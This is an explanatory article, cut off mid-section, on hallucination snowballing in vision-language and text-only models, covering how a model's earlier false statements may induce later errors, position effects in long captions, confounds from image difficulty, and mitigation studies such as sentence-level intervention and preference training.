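# Hallucination snowballing: how a vision-language model's own text misleads it about an image

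## What snowballing is, and how a model comes to read its own words

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. It can describe a photograph and answer questions about it, with the photograph available throughout the conversation. Such models sometimes name an object that the image does not contain, an error that researchers call object hallucination. This error can cause hallucination snowballing, in which the false statement stays in the text the model works from and leads the model to make further errors that it would not otherwise have made.

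*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the first error. A captioning system described a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but the photograph shows no bench. That system wrote only one sentence. Suppose a chat assistant had written it instead, and a user who cannot see the photograph then asked what the bench is made of. The assistant would have both the photograph and its own sentence to answer from. It might correct itself, or it might reply that the bench is wooden.

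Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, illustrate the risk with a visually impaired user who wants to cross a street. The model gives the right advice when the question comes alone, but an error in its own earlier output leads it to advise crossing. In a preliminary study, they asked three models (OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2) to describe images in detail. They then asked about each error in the descriptions, once within the conversation and once separately. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked separately, which excluded cases where the model gets the image wrong regardless of context. Within the conversation, more than 59% of the answers to the remaining questions repeated the model's earlier error.

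### From an image to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted to the same form before the model can use it. In the common design that *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls patch-based, an encoder cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and refines each vector using the others. Another trained component, the projector, then converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors of the length that the language model uses for words.

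Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the open model LLaVA this way, with a single trained matrix as its projector. Many of the experiments on hallucination use its successor, LLaVA-1.5. It turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 visual tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), so each token starts from a square of 14 by 14 pixels. The later LLaVA-NeXT can use up to 2,880 tokens for one image.

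The language model receives the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence. From this sequence it computes logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns them into probabilities. A selection rule then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of the sequence at step t as N + T + t, for N visual tokens, T prompt tokens and t answer tokens. With 576 visual tokens and a 24-token prompt, the model starts from 600 tokens. After it has written 200 more, a quarter of the sequence is tokens it wrote itself. Each new token therefore depends on the tokens the model has already written, which is called self-conditioning.

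A model "reads" earlier text through attention, which passes information between tokens. In each layer, every token has a query vector and a key vector. The model scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other and dividing by a constant. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the token takes in information from the others in proportion to those weights. The weights are an uncertain guide to what decided an answer, and Bousselham and colleagues cite several studies that support this. A more direct measure is visual influence, which is how much the next token would change if someone altered or removed the image.

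Nothing in this procedure treats a new turn of the conversation as a fresh start. When the user asks a second question, the model works from the image, the first question, its first answer and the new question, in one sequence. Zhong and colleagues write the probability of the next token as

p(next token | v, h, x, y)

where v is the image, h the dialogue history, x the current question and y the part of the current answer already written. The model's own words therefore enter twice, through h and through y, and no label separates the true ones from the false ones.

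Training also gives the model little reason to distrust its own earlier answers. LLaVA's training formula makes each token of an answer depend on the answer tokens of all earlier turns. Text-only GPT-4, not LLaVA, wrote those answers, using captions and the positions of objects. Of the 158,000 training examples, 58,000 were such conversations. Training treated all of the assistant's earlier answers as correct.

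### Why a false sentence leaves the stored image untouched

Language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) defines the attention score as minus infinity whenever a token would attend to a later one, and softmax turns that score into a weight of exactly zero.

Most vision-language models place the image before the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing is Understanding* that the visual tokens therefore have the same representations whatever the user asks. Bousselham and colleagues note that these representations also stay the same as the model writes its answer. Software can compute the visual tokens' vectors once, store them and reuse them for the rest of the conversation.

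The stored vectors for the photograph are therefore unchanged after the assistant writes its sentence about the bench. The sentence can affect only later tokens. When the user asks about the bench, the tokens of the question and the reply draw on both the photograph and the false sentence. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so weight on the word "bench" leaves less for the image. The model may rely on the false sentence, but the correct information is still available to it, at least to the extent that the encoder captured the relevant detail.

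This conclusion depends on the order of the sequence and on the mask, and both can vary. In training, Liu and colleagues placed the first question before or after the image at random. A question placed before the image can shape the visual tokens, but the model's answers cannot because they always follow the image. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* describes a mask that lets visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, but not to later text. Wang and colleagues go further and let visual tokens attend to the user's question, with an average gain of 6.2% over 12 benchmarks. The tokens their model generates still follow the ordinary causal rule. They also propose a general version for sequences that mix several images and texts, in which a token may attend to any token of another modality. Under that version, an earlier answer could in principle reach the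 visual tokens if the system processed the whole conversation again as new input.

In an ordinary model, if the user uploads the photograph again after the false sentence, the second copy's visual tokens can draw on that sentence because they come later in the sequence.

### The origin in text-only models

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a study of models that took no images. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and none did. Because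 the correct answer was the same throughout each set, a model defending a wrong answer needed a particular kind of made-up support: a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that was not on the list.

The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Zhang and colleagues argue that these questions need more steps of work than a model can do while computing a single token, so the opening word is often wrong and the model then generates an explanation to support it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and factorised it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

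The team repeated this check for every wrong answer, extracting the false claim from the explanation and asking the same model about it in a new session.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers of 500 | ChatGPT: false claims it then rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers of 500 | GPT-4: false claims it then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |
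| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87.03%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% for its false factors to 97% for its false flights. Its average uses a printed rate of 68.6% for the senators, but the printed counts, 98 of 153, give 64%. The flights are the closest parallel to a conversation about an image, since the list of flights stays in the input, as a photograph would. Both models invented flights even with the list in the input, and both rejected more than 94% of those flights when asked about them in isolation.

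These percentages are somewhat weaker evidence than they look. The claim being rechecked was always false, so a model that tends to answer "No" would do well. A new session also changes the task from defending an answer to judging a single claim. A second experiment tests the effect of the early commitment more directly. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step", which moves the reasoning ahead of the answer, cut ChatGPT's average error rate from 60.13% to 9.40% and GPT-4's from 83.40% to 3.87%. But the instruction also gives the model more steps in which to compute, so the whole drop can't be attributed to avoiding a wrong first word. Choosing tokens more randomly made little difference to either model.

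Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call exposure bias. A language model is trained to continue correct text, but in use it continues its own text, which may be wrong. LLaVA's training also fits this description, because the earlier answers in its training conversations were written in advance.

### A definition that can be tested

In the definition of Zhang and colleagues, an early mistake leads to more mistakes that the model "otherwise would not make". For conversations about images, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, describe instead a course of events: an incorrect object enters in an early turn, the model treats it as fact and builds on it, and the answers stay coherent while they drift away from the image. The description is apt, but a conversation could follow that course for other reasons. The word "otherwise" is what makes the claim testable,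 and it translates into a difference of two probabilities:

snowballing effect = P(later error | v, c with s) − P(later error | v, c without s)

The image v is the same in both terms, s is the earlier false statement, and c is everything else in the context, including the current question. The statement s can come from an earlier turn or from earlier in the same answer. Suppose the assistant confirms the bench in 80 of 100 attempts when its own false sentence is in the context, and in 30 of 100 when it is not. The effect is 50 percentage points. The other 30 points are ordinary object hallucination, not caused by the model's own text. The effect can also be negative, if the false sentence prompts the model to check the image and correct itself.

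The "without s" condition can be set up in several ways. Deleting the false statement also shortens the context. Replacing it with a true statement may reveal the answer to the model, and replacing it with an irrelevant one keeps some text in place but changes the subject. Each option gives a somewhat different baseline, so anyone who plants a false dialogue to measure the effect has to choose one.

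The formula also needs a rule for what counts as an error. For captions the usual measure is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues. It uses a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to 80 kinds of object in the MSCOCO image collection. An object counts as hallucinated if neither the human labels nor the human-written captions for that image include it. CHAIR reports either the share of object mentions that are hallucinated (0.33 for the bench caption, one of three) or the share of sentences that contain a hallucinated object.

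### Four explanations of why errors pile up

Errors that accumulate over a long answer or conversation have at least four possible explanations, with different implications for the formula.

The most direct explanation is that the model treats the false text as evidence. Once "bench" is in the context, a wooden seat and a park become more probable continuations, just as they would if the sentence were true. If so, the effect should be large even in a short exchange, and it should depend on what the statement says, so that a false mention of a bench causes errors about benches but does not affect answers about the phone.

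Alternatively, the influence of the image may fall as the text grows, whether or not the text is true. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that a model depends less on the image as it generates, so the later part of an answer depends mainly on the text before it. Jiang and colleagues use the term "visual fading" for a related idea, in which accumulated text suppresses visual evidence that is still present. Their account involves errors as well as length, because the text they describe contains earlier mistakes. If length alone caused the harm, accurate text would do as much harm as false text of the same length, and deleting one false sentence would change little.

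A model may also run out of visible things to describe. A request for a detailed description encourages it to keep going after it has named the obvious objects, and the easiest things to add are those that usually appear with them. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) finds that hallucinated objects are more common later in an answer, and links this to the model extrapolating from a context that is already nearly complete. If this explanation is right, the late errors would occur even if every earlier sentence were true, so the effect in the formula would be close to zero however steeply the errors rise.

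Finally, the image may have been hard from the start. Wang and colleagues show a parking sign with several panels that allows two hours' parking at the time in question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2-Small read it as "No Parking", and a third model, Molmo, read it as a passenger loading zone. No earlier answer had misled any of them. If a model misreads such a sign in its first answer and again in its third, the two errors share a cause, and the first need not have produced the second. Rohrbach and colleagues distinguished this kind of visual misclassification from errors caused by relying too much on which words usually go together, and found that captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make the second kind of error. A hard image may still contribute to snowballing, because weak visual evidence does less to counter a false sentence in the model's earlier text.

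## Where errors fall in long image descriptions

When a vision-language model describes an image at length, the objects it names late are more often hallucinated than those it names early. Han, Cho and Hong (2026) measured this pattern in LLaVA-1.5 in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*. They took three samples of 500 MSCOCO images, had the model caption each image with greedy decoding, and split the 1,500 captions at closing punctuation into 4,989 sentence-like claims. They used CHAIR to identify hallucinated objects.

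| Position of the claim | Share of object mentions that are hallucinated | Share of object-naming claims with at least one hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12% | 6.67% |
| Second | 6.81% | 10.47% |
| Third | 9.74% | 13.60% |
| Fourth or later | 17.92% | 19.90% |

An object mentioned in the fourth claim or later was more than four times as likely to be false as one mentioned in the first. The last row combines several positions because fewer captions had that many claims; the average was 3.3.

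Longer captions have a higher overall hallucination rate. Across all positions, 7.07% of the object mentions in Han and colleagues' captions were hallucinated. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) let the same model write up to 512 tokens. Its captions averaged 118 tokens, and 14.0% of their object mentions were hallucinated. Length may not explain the whole increase, because the images differed and Wang and Lai counted only the first mention of each object in a caption, which raises the rate if models repeat real objects more often than false ones.

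The other common measure, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, rose from 21.93% to 50.0% between the same two studies. It is a poor guide to late errors because it rises with caption length even if every claim is equally reliable. With a constant 5% risk per claim, 19% of four-claim captions and 40% of ten-claim captions would contain an error. The table avoids this problem by giving a separate rate for each position.

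### How general the pattern is

The observation that errors come more often late in a description dates from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues reported it in their work on LURE, a model that corrects finished image descriptions. They treated late position as one of three factors behind hallucination, along with objects that usually appear together and the model's uncertainty about the object. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, found the same pattern in M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 captions that the open model InstructBLIP wrote and people labelled by hand. The passages marked as inaccurate were mostly in the later part of the captions.

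The human labels are useful because CHAIR makes mistakes. Wang and Lai found that its word matching counts the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and the dog in "no dog" as a claim that a dog is present. These errors made up 127 of the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR counted in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, but only 9 of 431 for LLaVA-1.5. Such errors probably had little effect on the figures in the table above.

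Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well the position of an object's first token detects hallucinations without the image or the rest of the caption. They used six open models and 5,000 MSCOCO images. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one real object, the hallucinated one came later about 80% of the time, averaged over the six models (chance is 50%). The best of seven purpose-built detectors, which use attention, internal vectors or output probabilities, reached 81%. Position predicted hallucination best for InstructBLIP (88.5%) and less well for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B (73.9%) and Gemma-4-E4B (72.2%).

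The error rate doesn't always keep rising, however. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a collection of captions with a correctness label for each sentence, most captioning models produce incorrect sentences most often in positions two to four, and the error rate falls again after the sixth sentence. The paper's explanation is that the opening sentence is a general summary, the next few give details, and the last ones are closing remarks. A closing remark about a scene's pleasant atmosphere makes few claims that could be wrong. *HalDec-Bench* counts errors of every kind and Han and colleagues count only objects, so the two curves are not directly comparable. Still, a fall at the end is hard to explain if each error simply makes the next one more likely. The error rate depends on a sentence's purpose in the description as well as its position.

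### Earlier errors after true sentences

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (October 2025) asked whether length itself causes the late errors. They gave each object a relative position score:

position score = index of the object in the answer ÷ length of the answer

An object's position score is its token position divided by the length of the answer, so an object at token 60 of an 80-token answer scores 0.75. In captions of 500 MSCOCO images by LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, hallucinated objects had higher scores than real ones, meaning they appeared closer to the end.

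The researchers then altered the images or the prompts, using 50 images because people had to label the altered versions again. In one condition they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer. In a further test they included zero, one or two sentences of description and padded every prompt to four sentences. Hallucinations appeared earlier when the prompt contained more description.

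Zheng and colleagues explain these results by two pressures on the model, which they call coherence and completeness. Coherence requires an answer to stay consistent with what it has already covered without repeating it. Completeness requires a full, properly structured description, even after the model has named everything it recognised. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a marina and, after a paragraph about the boats, wrote "In addition to the boats, there are a few people scattered throughout the scene", although there were no people in the image. Sun and colleagues noticed the same pattern, and suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learned in training to open with "This image features" and to begin a later paragraph with "In addition to", whether or not there is anything to add.

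This account is an alternative to snowballing because it doesn't require an earlier false statement. The sentences that Zheng and colleagues added to the prompt described objects that were in the image, yet the errors came sooner. If the account is right, letting the model stop earlier would help more than deleting a false sentence.

The position score measures where errors fall, not how many there are, so the average can be earlier even if the number of errors is the same or lower. The score also depends on the length of the answer, and it drops if the answer gets longer while the error stays at the same token. A model asked for "other details" is meant to skip the obvious objects, so its answer starts roughly where an ordinary caption would be halfway through. Cropping leaves fewer things to describe, but it also cuts objects off at the edges, which may make them harder to recognise. Snowballing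 may still be an additional cause, but given the experiment's results, it isn't needed to explain why errors come late.

Zheng and colleagues also compared attention maps, which record how much weight the model puts on each part of the image as it writes an object's name. Within a caption, the maps of two hallucinated objects resembled each other more than the maps of two real ones. The model concentrated the weight on the relevant region for real objects and scattered it for hallucinated ones. The researchers take these patterns as a sign of the conflict between staying on familiar regions and moving to new ones.

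They built a detector based on this resemblance. They removed the end-of-answer marker from a finished caption and added the words "There is also", so that the model had to name another object. They then compared that object's attention map with the maps of the objects already in the caption, and treated a close match as a sign of hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5, this separated hallucinated from real objects better than position did (82.3 against 70.7, on the scale where 50 is chance). Chen and colleagues got 83.4 for position with the same model, possibly because they scored only the first mention of each object. Real objects mentioned again near the end of a caption would weaken the link between position and error.

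The attention result fits several explanations of the error. An object that isn't in the image has no region there, so we would expect scattered attention whether the cause was an earlier false statement, a learned template or a blurred photograph.

Finally, they captioned each image with five different prompts and counted how often the same false objects came back. Objects that appeared in only one of the five answers made up about 30% of the total, but that total counts an object once for every answer it appears in, so a false chair in all five answers counts five times. If each false object is counted only once, between 46% and 68% of them appeared in a single answer. That still leaves a lot of recurrence, given that the wording before the error differed each time. It suggests that something about the image, or the kind of scene it shows, makes certain false objects likely whatever the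 model has just written.

### Sentences that begin with "The"

Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, found that the rise in errors depends on how a sentence starts. They divided the sentences in LLaVA-1.5's captions into those that begin with "The" and all others, and tracked the probability that the model gave to hallucinated words as the caption grew. The probability rose only slightly in sentences beginning with "The" but sharply in the others, and the gap was widest late in the caption.

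The word before a noun made a similar difference. Among the nouns classified as real or hallucinated, 150 of the 2,574 that followed "the" were hallucinated (5.8%), compared with 248 of the 1,101 that followed "a" (22.5%). The model's choice of noun was also more uncertain after "a". Its average entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens, was 3.19 after "a" and 2.00 after "the".

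Ha and colleagues suggest that after "The", the model returns to things it described earlier, when the image still had a strong influence on its text. "A" usually introduces something new. If distance from the image were the only cause of late errors, both kinds of sentence should get worse at about the same rate.

A model elaborating on an object it had wrongly named would refer back to it in a sentence such as "The bench is wooden". If such elaboration were a major source of late errors, errors should become much more common in later sentences starting with "The", but they increase only a little. Snowballing could still work by association, with a wrongly named bench making the model more likely to add "a park" or "a tree". The opening words were not randomly assigned, though, so "The" may not be what makes these sentences safer. The model may use it mainly when it has a clearly visible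 object to describe or has reached its closing remarks.

### Hard objects and hard images

Models usually describe large, obvious things first. Chen and colleagues point out that later objects are therefore smaller and harder to recognise, which could produce the rising curve without any influence from earlier text. To test this, they asked models to describe the smallest and least obvious elements first. Hallucinations then came much earlier in the caption. Position had identified hallucinations better than detectors that use only the model's output probabilities, but it lost this advantage under the new prompt. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, two attention-based detectors that depend heavily on position fell close to chance. The comparison used objects the model had named under both prompts, and the size of the shift varied between models.

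When an answer opens with doubtful objects, its later claims follow more false text, so strong snowballing should have kept those claims unreliable. The weaker link between position and error is some evidence against strong snowballing. It isn't decisive, because the later claims were about prominent objects, and a false sentence would affect those claims least.

Difficulty varies between images as well as within them. In *HalDec-Bench*, most models made more errors on illustrations and images containing text than on photographs of buildings or scenery. Several errors in a finished caption may therefore reflect a difficult image rather than snowballing. Wang and Lai print a LLaVA-1.5 caption of a man leaning against a refrigerator, in which the model names a bowl, a microwave and a cup that are not in the image's labels. The false bowl may have led to the false cup, or all three may have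 come from the kitchen setting and an image that was difficult from the start. Counting how often one error follows another cannot distinguish these explanations, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a model captions 4,000 images, half easy and half hard. Each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong on an easy image and a 30% chance on a hard one. The claims on each image are independent, so an error in one has no effect on the next and there is no snowballing.

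| | Easy images | Hard images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| First claim wrong | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| First claim wrong, second also wrong | 5 | 180 | 185 |
| First claim right | 1,900 | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| First claim right, second wrong | 95 | 420 | 515 |

The second claim is wrong in 185 of the 700 captions with a wrong first claim (26%) and in 515 of the 3,300 with a correct one (16%). This gap of ten percentage points arises only because hard images make up half of all the images but 86% of those with a wrong first claim. Seen alone, the last column could wrongly suggest that an early error raises the risk of another. The apparent effect even grows with further errors, since a third claim is wrong 29% of the time after two errors and 14% of the time after two correct claims.

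In this example the average error rate is 17.5% at every position, so a mixture of easy and hard images explains why errors cluster but not why they become more common later in a caption. But if captions of easy images end after three claims and captions of hard images continue to a fourth, the error rate rises from 17.5% to 30% at the fourth claim, although the risk for each image stays the same. Something similar could affect the figures for LLaVA-1.5, because only some of its captions reached a fourth claim. Han and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole images, which accounts for several claims coming from the same image but not for a change in which images remain.

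Comparing each image only with itself removes the first error's apparent effect on the second claim. The second claim is wrong 5% of the time on the easy images and 30% of the time on the hard ones, whether or not the first was wrong. With real captions, one could generate many answers for each image and compare those that begin with an error with those that do not. The two groups may still differ in other ways, for instance if the answers with an early error started with the hardest object in the scene. A cleaner comparison changes only the early statement and keeps the image and everything else the same.

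## Changing an early sentence, or re-asking a claim on its own

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, changed an early sentence in captions by LLaVA-1.5, let the model finish each one, and compared the results.

### Replacing one sentence of a caption

The experiment used 300 MSCOCO images. The model wrote the first sentence of each caption as usual, then sampled five candidates for the second. A parser listed the objects in each candidate, and Grounding DINO, a separate model that locates named objects in a picture, checked whether they were there. The team kept a candidate that named no objects missing from the image and let the model continue from it. For comparison, the model also captioned the images with greedy decoding throughout.

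After a clean second sentence, the later sentences named fewer false objects and more real ones. Replacing only the third sentence had a similar effect. Peng and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They do give figures for a version that filtered false objects out of every sentence. On Object HalBench, a caption test with 300 images, the share of captions with at least one false object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 27.9% to 17.6%. But filtering every sentence would lower both rates even if earlier errors didn't cause later ones.

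The one-sentence version is more informative. Both conditions use the same images, so differences in image difficulty can't explain the result. However, the edit replaces the whole sentence, not just the false claim. Suppose the original sentence falsely said "She is sitting on a bench." The replacement might be "She is sitting down," which removes little except the bench, but it might also be "Her coat is grey," which changes the subject, or "The mood is relaxed," which names no object. After a sentence about the mood, the model still has all the visible objects left to describe, so its later sentences could contain more real objects and fewer false ones even if the bench would not have influenced them.

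The filter may also steer the caption towards easier content. A detector finds large, clear objects most reliably, so candidates about such objects are more likely to pass, and the model may then keep describing them. The replacement is also randomly sampled, unlike the comparison caption. Replacing a clean second sentence with another clean one would show how much of the effect comes from simply resampling a sentence.

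One result from Peng and colleagues is evidence for snowballing. If late errors occur only because the model runs out of things to describe, a true sentence about a new object should use up material and make the errors appear earlier, but they found the opposite. This argument works only if the replacement sentences named real objects, and the paper doesn't describe their content.

The reverse edit would insert a false sentence into a correct answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes a way to produce such a sentence. The method picks an object that is not in the image but often appears with the objects in the answer. It has the model write a sentence about that object without seeing the image, then replaces one of the original sentences with it. Because the method is meant to produce bad examples for training, it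 can leave the later sentences unchanged. To measure snowballing, a researcher would instead delete everything after the false sentence and let the model continue.

### Training on the first false sentence

Filtering is slow because the model has to write each sentence several times. Peng and colleagues therefore trained the model to avoid false sentences, using a method called SENTINEL. They used about 4,000 images from another collection, Visual Genome. For each image, the model sampled several versions of the next sentence, and two detectors checked the objects. The team ignored objects on which the detectors disagreed. Each training example pairs a clean sentence with a false one that could follow the same text. The clean sentence is then added to the text, and the process repeats. The text before each pair therefore contains no detected error, so the false sentence would introduce the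 first one in the caption.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. For image v, prompt q, earlier text c, clean sentence y⁺ and false sentence y⁻, the training minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | v, q, c) / π₀(y⁺ | v, q, c)] − β log[π(y⁻ | v, q, c) / π₀(y⁻ | v, q, c)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The earlier text c affects the probabilities, but the training compares only the two candidate sentences.

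With 8,600 such pairs, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a false object fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. Newer models started lower, at about 14% to 15%, and fell to 5% or less. Scores on general question-answering tests hardly changed or rose slightly. Peng and colleagues also varied the training data:

| Training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with a false object | Object mentions that are false |
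|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.7% | 27.9% |
| Sentence pairs after clean text | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Pairs from the first false sentence only | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Sentence pairs after the model's ordinary text | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Sentence pairs after text with false sentences | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Whole captions, clean against false | 10.1% | 5.5% |

Training on the first false sentence alone gave most of the benefit, as one would expect if the first error leads to the others. But training on pairs that followed false text still cut the rate from 52.7% to 14.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a general preference for sentences without false objects, which would reduce errors at every position whether or not one error causes the next.

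The trained model may also say less. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the detail of the captions, and the average rose slightly, from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10, but they don't report how many of the real objects the captions cover. In one of their examples, the original model described a bathroom with a bathtub, a shower, bottles, a toothbrush and a cup. The trained model described only a mirror, two sinks and the colour scheme. GPT-4V's description of the same photograph includes a shower, so the trained model probably left out a real object along with the errors.

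### Asking about each object separately

Another approach is to leave the caption unchanged and ask the model about its claims one at a time. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 captions, extracted the objects mentioned, and asked the same model whether each was in the image, telling it to answer only yes or no. In about 10% of cases, the model answered "No", contradicting its own caption. When it did, the results from object detectors tended to match the "No".

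Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked such answers by hand, using 100 questions for each of two models. When asked whether an object was in the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right in 94% of its "No" answers and 97% of its "Yes" answers. It was less reliable about attributes such as colour and number (80% for "No" and 82% for "Yes") and about relations between objects (77% and 74%). These percentages come from small samples, since the 100 questions covered all three types of claim.

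Combining the two studies gives only a rough estimate, because their captions were different. Of 100 objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions, the model would deny about 10 when re-asked, of which 9.4 would be absent from the image. It would confirm the other 90, of which 2.7 would be absent. Re-asking would therefore catch 9.4 of the 12.1 false objects, or about three-quarters. Unlike in the text-only experiments of Zhang and colleagues, most of the rechecked claims were true, so a model that always said "No" would have been right only about 12% of the time.

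So the model could often use the image to reject an object it had just described. For those objects, a poor image or a weak encoder can't be the whole explanation. Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, found related evidence within captions. They gave models a fixed caption containing a hallucination and recorded the scores for each next word. The truthful word was often still among the five highest-scoring words, but greedy decoding picks only the top one.

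Re-asking a claim on its own is weaker evidence that earlier false text caused the error. A yes-or-no question names the object, so the model only has to check for it, while in a caption it must choose what to mention. Han, Hao and colleagues accept that the short questions are easier, and Sun and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5's training included questions in this format. Re-asking also removes the whole caption, including its true sentences. If the model also corrects the first false object in a caption when re-asked, the reason must be the change of task or the removal of true text, because no earlier false object can have caused that error.

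A fairer comparison keeps the question the same and varies only the model's own text. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) placed the model's own caption beside the image, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, fell by nearly ten percentage points on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucination. They also wrote pairs of questions about the same image, one about the whole scene and one about a detail. The same caption improved answers about the scene and harmed answers about the detail, depending on whether it covered what the question asked about. A model's own text can therefore mislead it by leaving something out, even when the text contains no false statement, which is a different effect from snowballing.

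Han, Hao and colleagues also turned re-asking into a training method. The model writes three captions for each image and answers short questions about the objects in them. Training then favours the captions with fewer "No" answers, along with similar preferences from question-answering tasks. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a false object fell from 53.6% to 4.7%, close to SENTINEL's 4.3%. This method ranks whole captions, regardless of where the first error falls, so SENTINEL's low error rate is not in itself evidence that the first error matters most. However, the method used about five times as many training pairs as SENTINEL. It also made captions less complete for the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the share of an image's labelled objects that its captions mentioned fell from 63.1% to 59.7%.

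### One error after another in text-only models

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how often one false claim follows another in models that take no images. The study used existing models without further training. Each wrote freely in response to prompts on 401 topics, and Anthropic's Claude, with web search, divided the responses into single claims and judged whether evidence supported each one. The main measure is the relative risk:

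relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

A value of one means that an unsupported claim makes no difference to the next claim. The results below are for four sizes of the open model Qwen3. "Mixed" responses contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | All responses: next claim unsupported after a supported / an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Mixed responses: the same two rates | Relative risk |
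|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% / 95% | 1.28 | 74% / 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 44% / 84% | 1.93 | 48% / 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 33% / 75% | 2.25 | 39% / 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 | 23% / 65% | 2.85 | 29% / 50% | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models make fewer errors but snowball faster. The relative risk does rise with size, but beyond 1.7 billion parameters it rises because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, while the extra risk after an unsupported one stays about the same. In mixed responses, the difference between the two error rates is 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20, 21 and 21 points for the next three in order of size.

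Limiting the sample to mixed responses is meant to control for topic difficulty, since it excludes topics on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The control is only partial, because errors can still cluster when some topics are harder than others, just as they can with images. Suppose that half the topics are easy, with a 10% chance that any claim is unsupported, and half are hard, with an 80% chance. If each response has eight claims and no claim affects another, the relative risk is 3.2 across all responses and 1.8 across mixed ones. This invented example has no snowballing, yet its relative risks are close to the 2.85 and 1.71 for the largest model in the table.

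Chakrabarti also fitted a statistical model that gives each response its own baseline error rate. Unsupported claims still became more common towards the end in almost every case. This method accounts better for hard topics, but the effect of position it shows could come from the tested model running out of accurate information.

The study's causal test changes how the model chooses its words after an error. A larger model from the same family, called the oracle, reads the text alongside the tested model. For each candidate token x, their disagreement is

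δ(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the tested model's probability and p₀ the oracle's. At points where the tested model gives unusually little weight to the oracle's preferred token, the experiment replaces the tested model's probabilities for two tokens with

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement. The constant λ penalises tokens whose disagreement is far from the average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. The spread of the disagreement shrinks to half or three-quarters of its original size. The tested model then continues writing, and Claude checks the claims.

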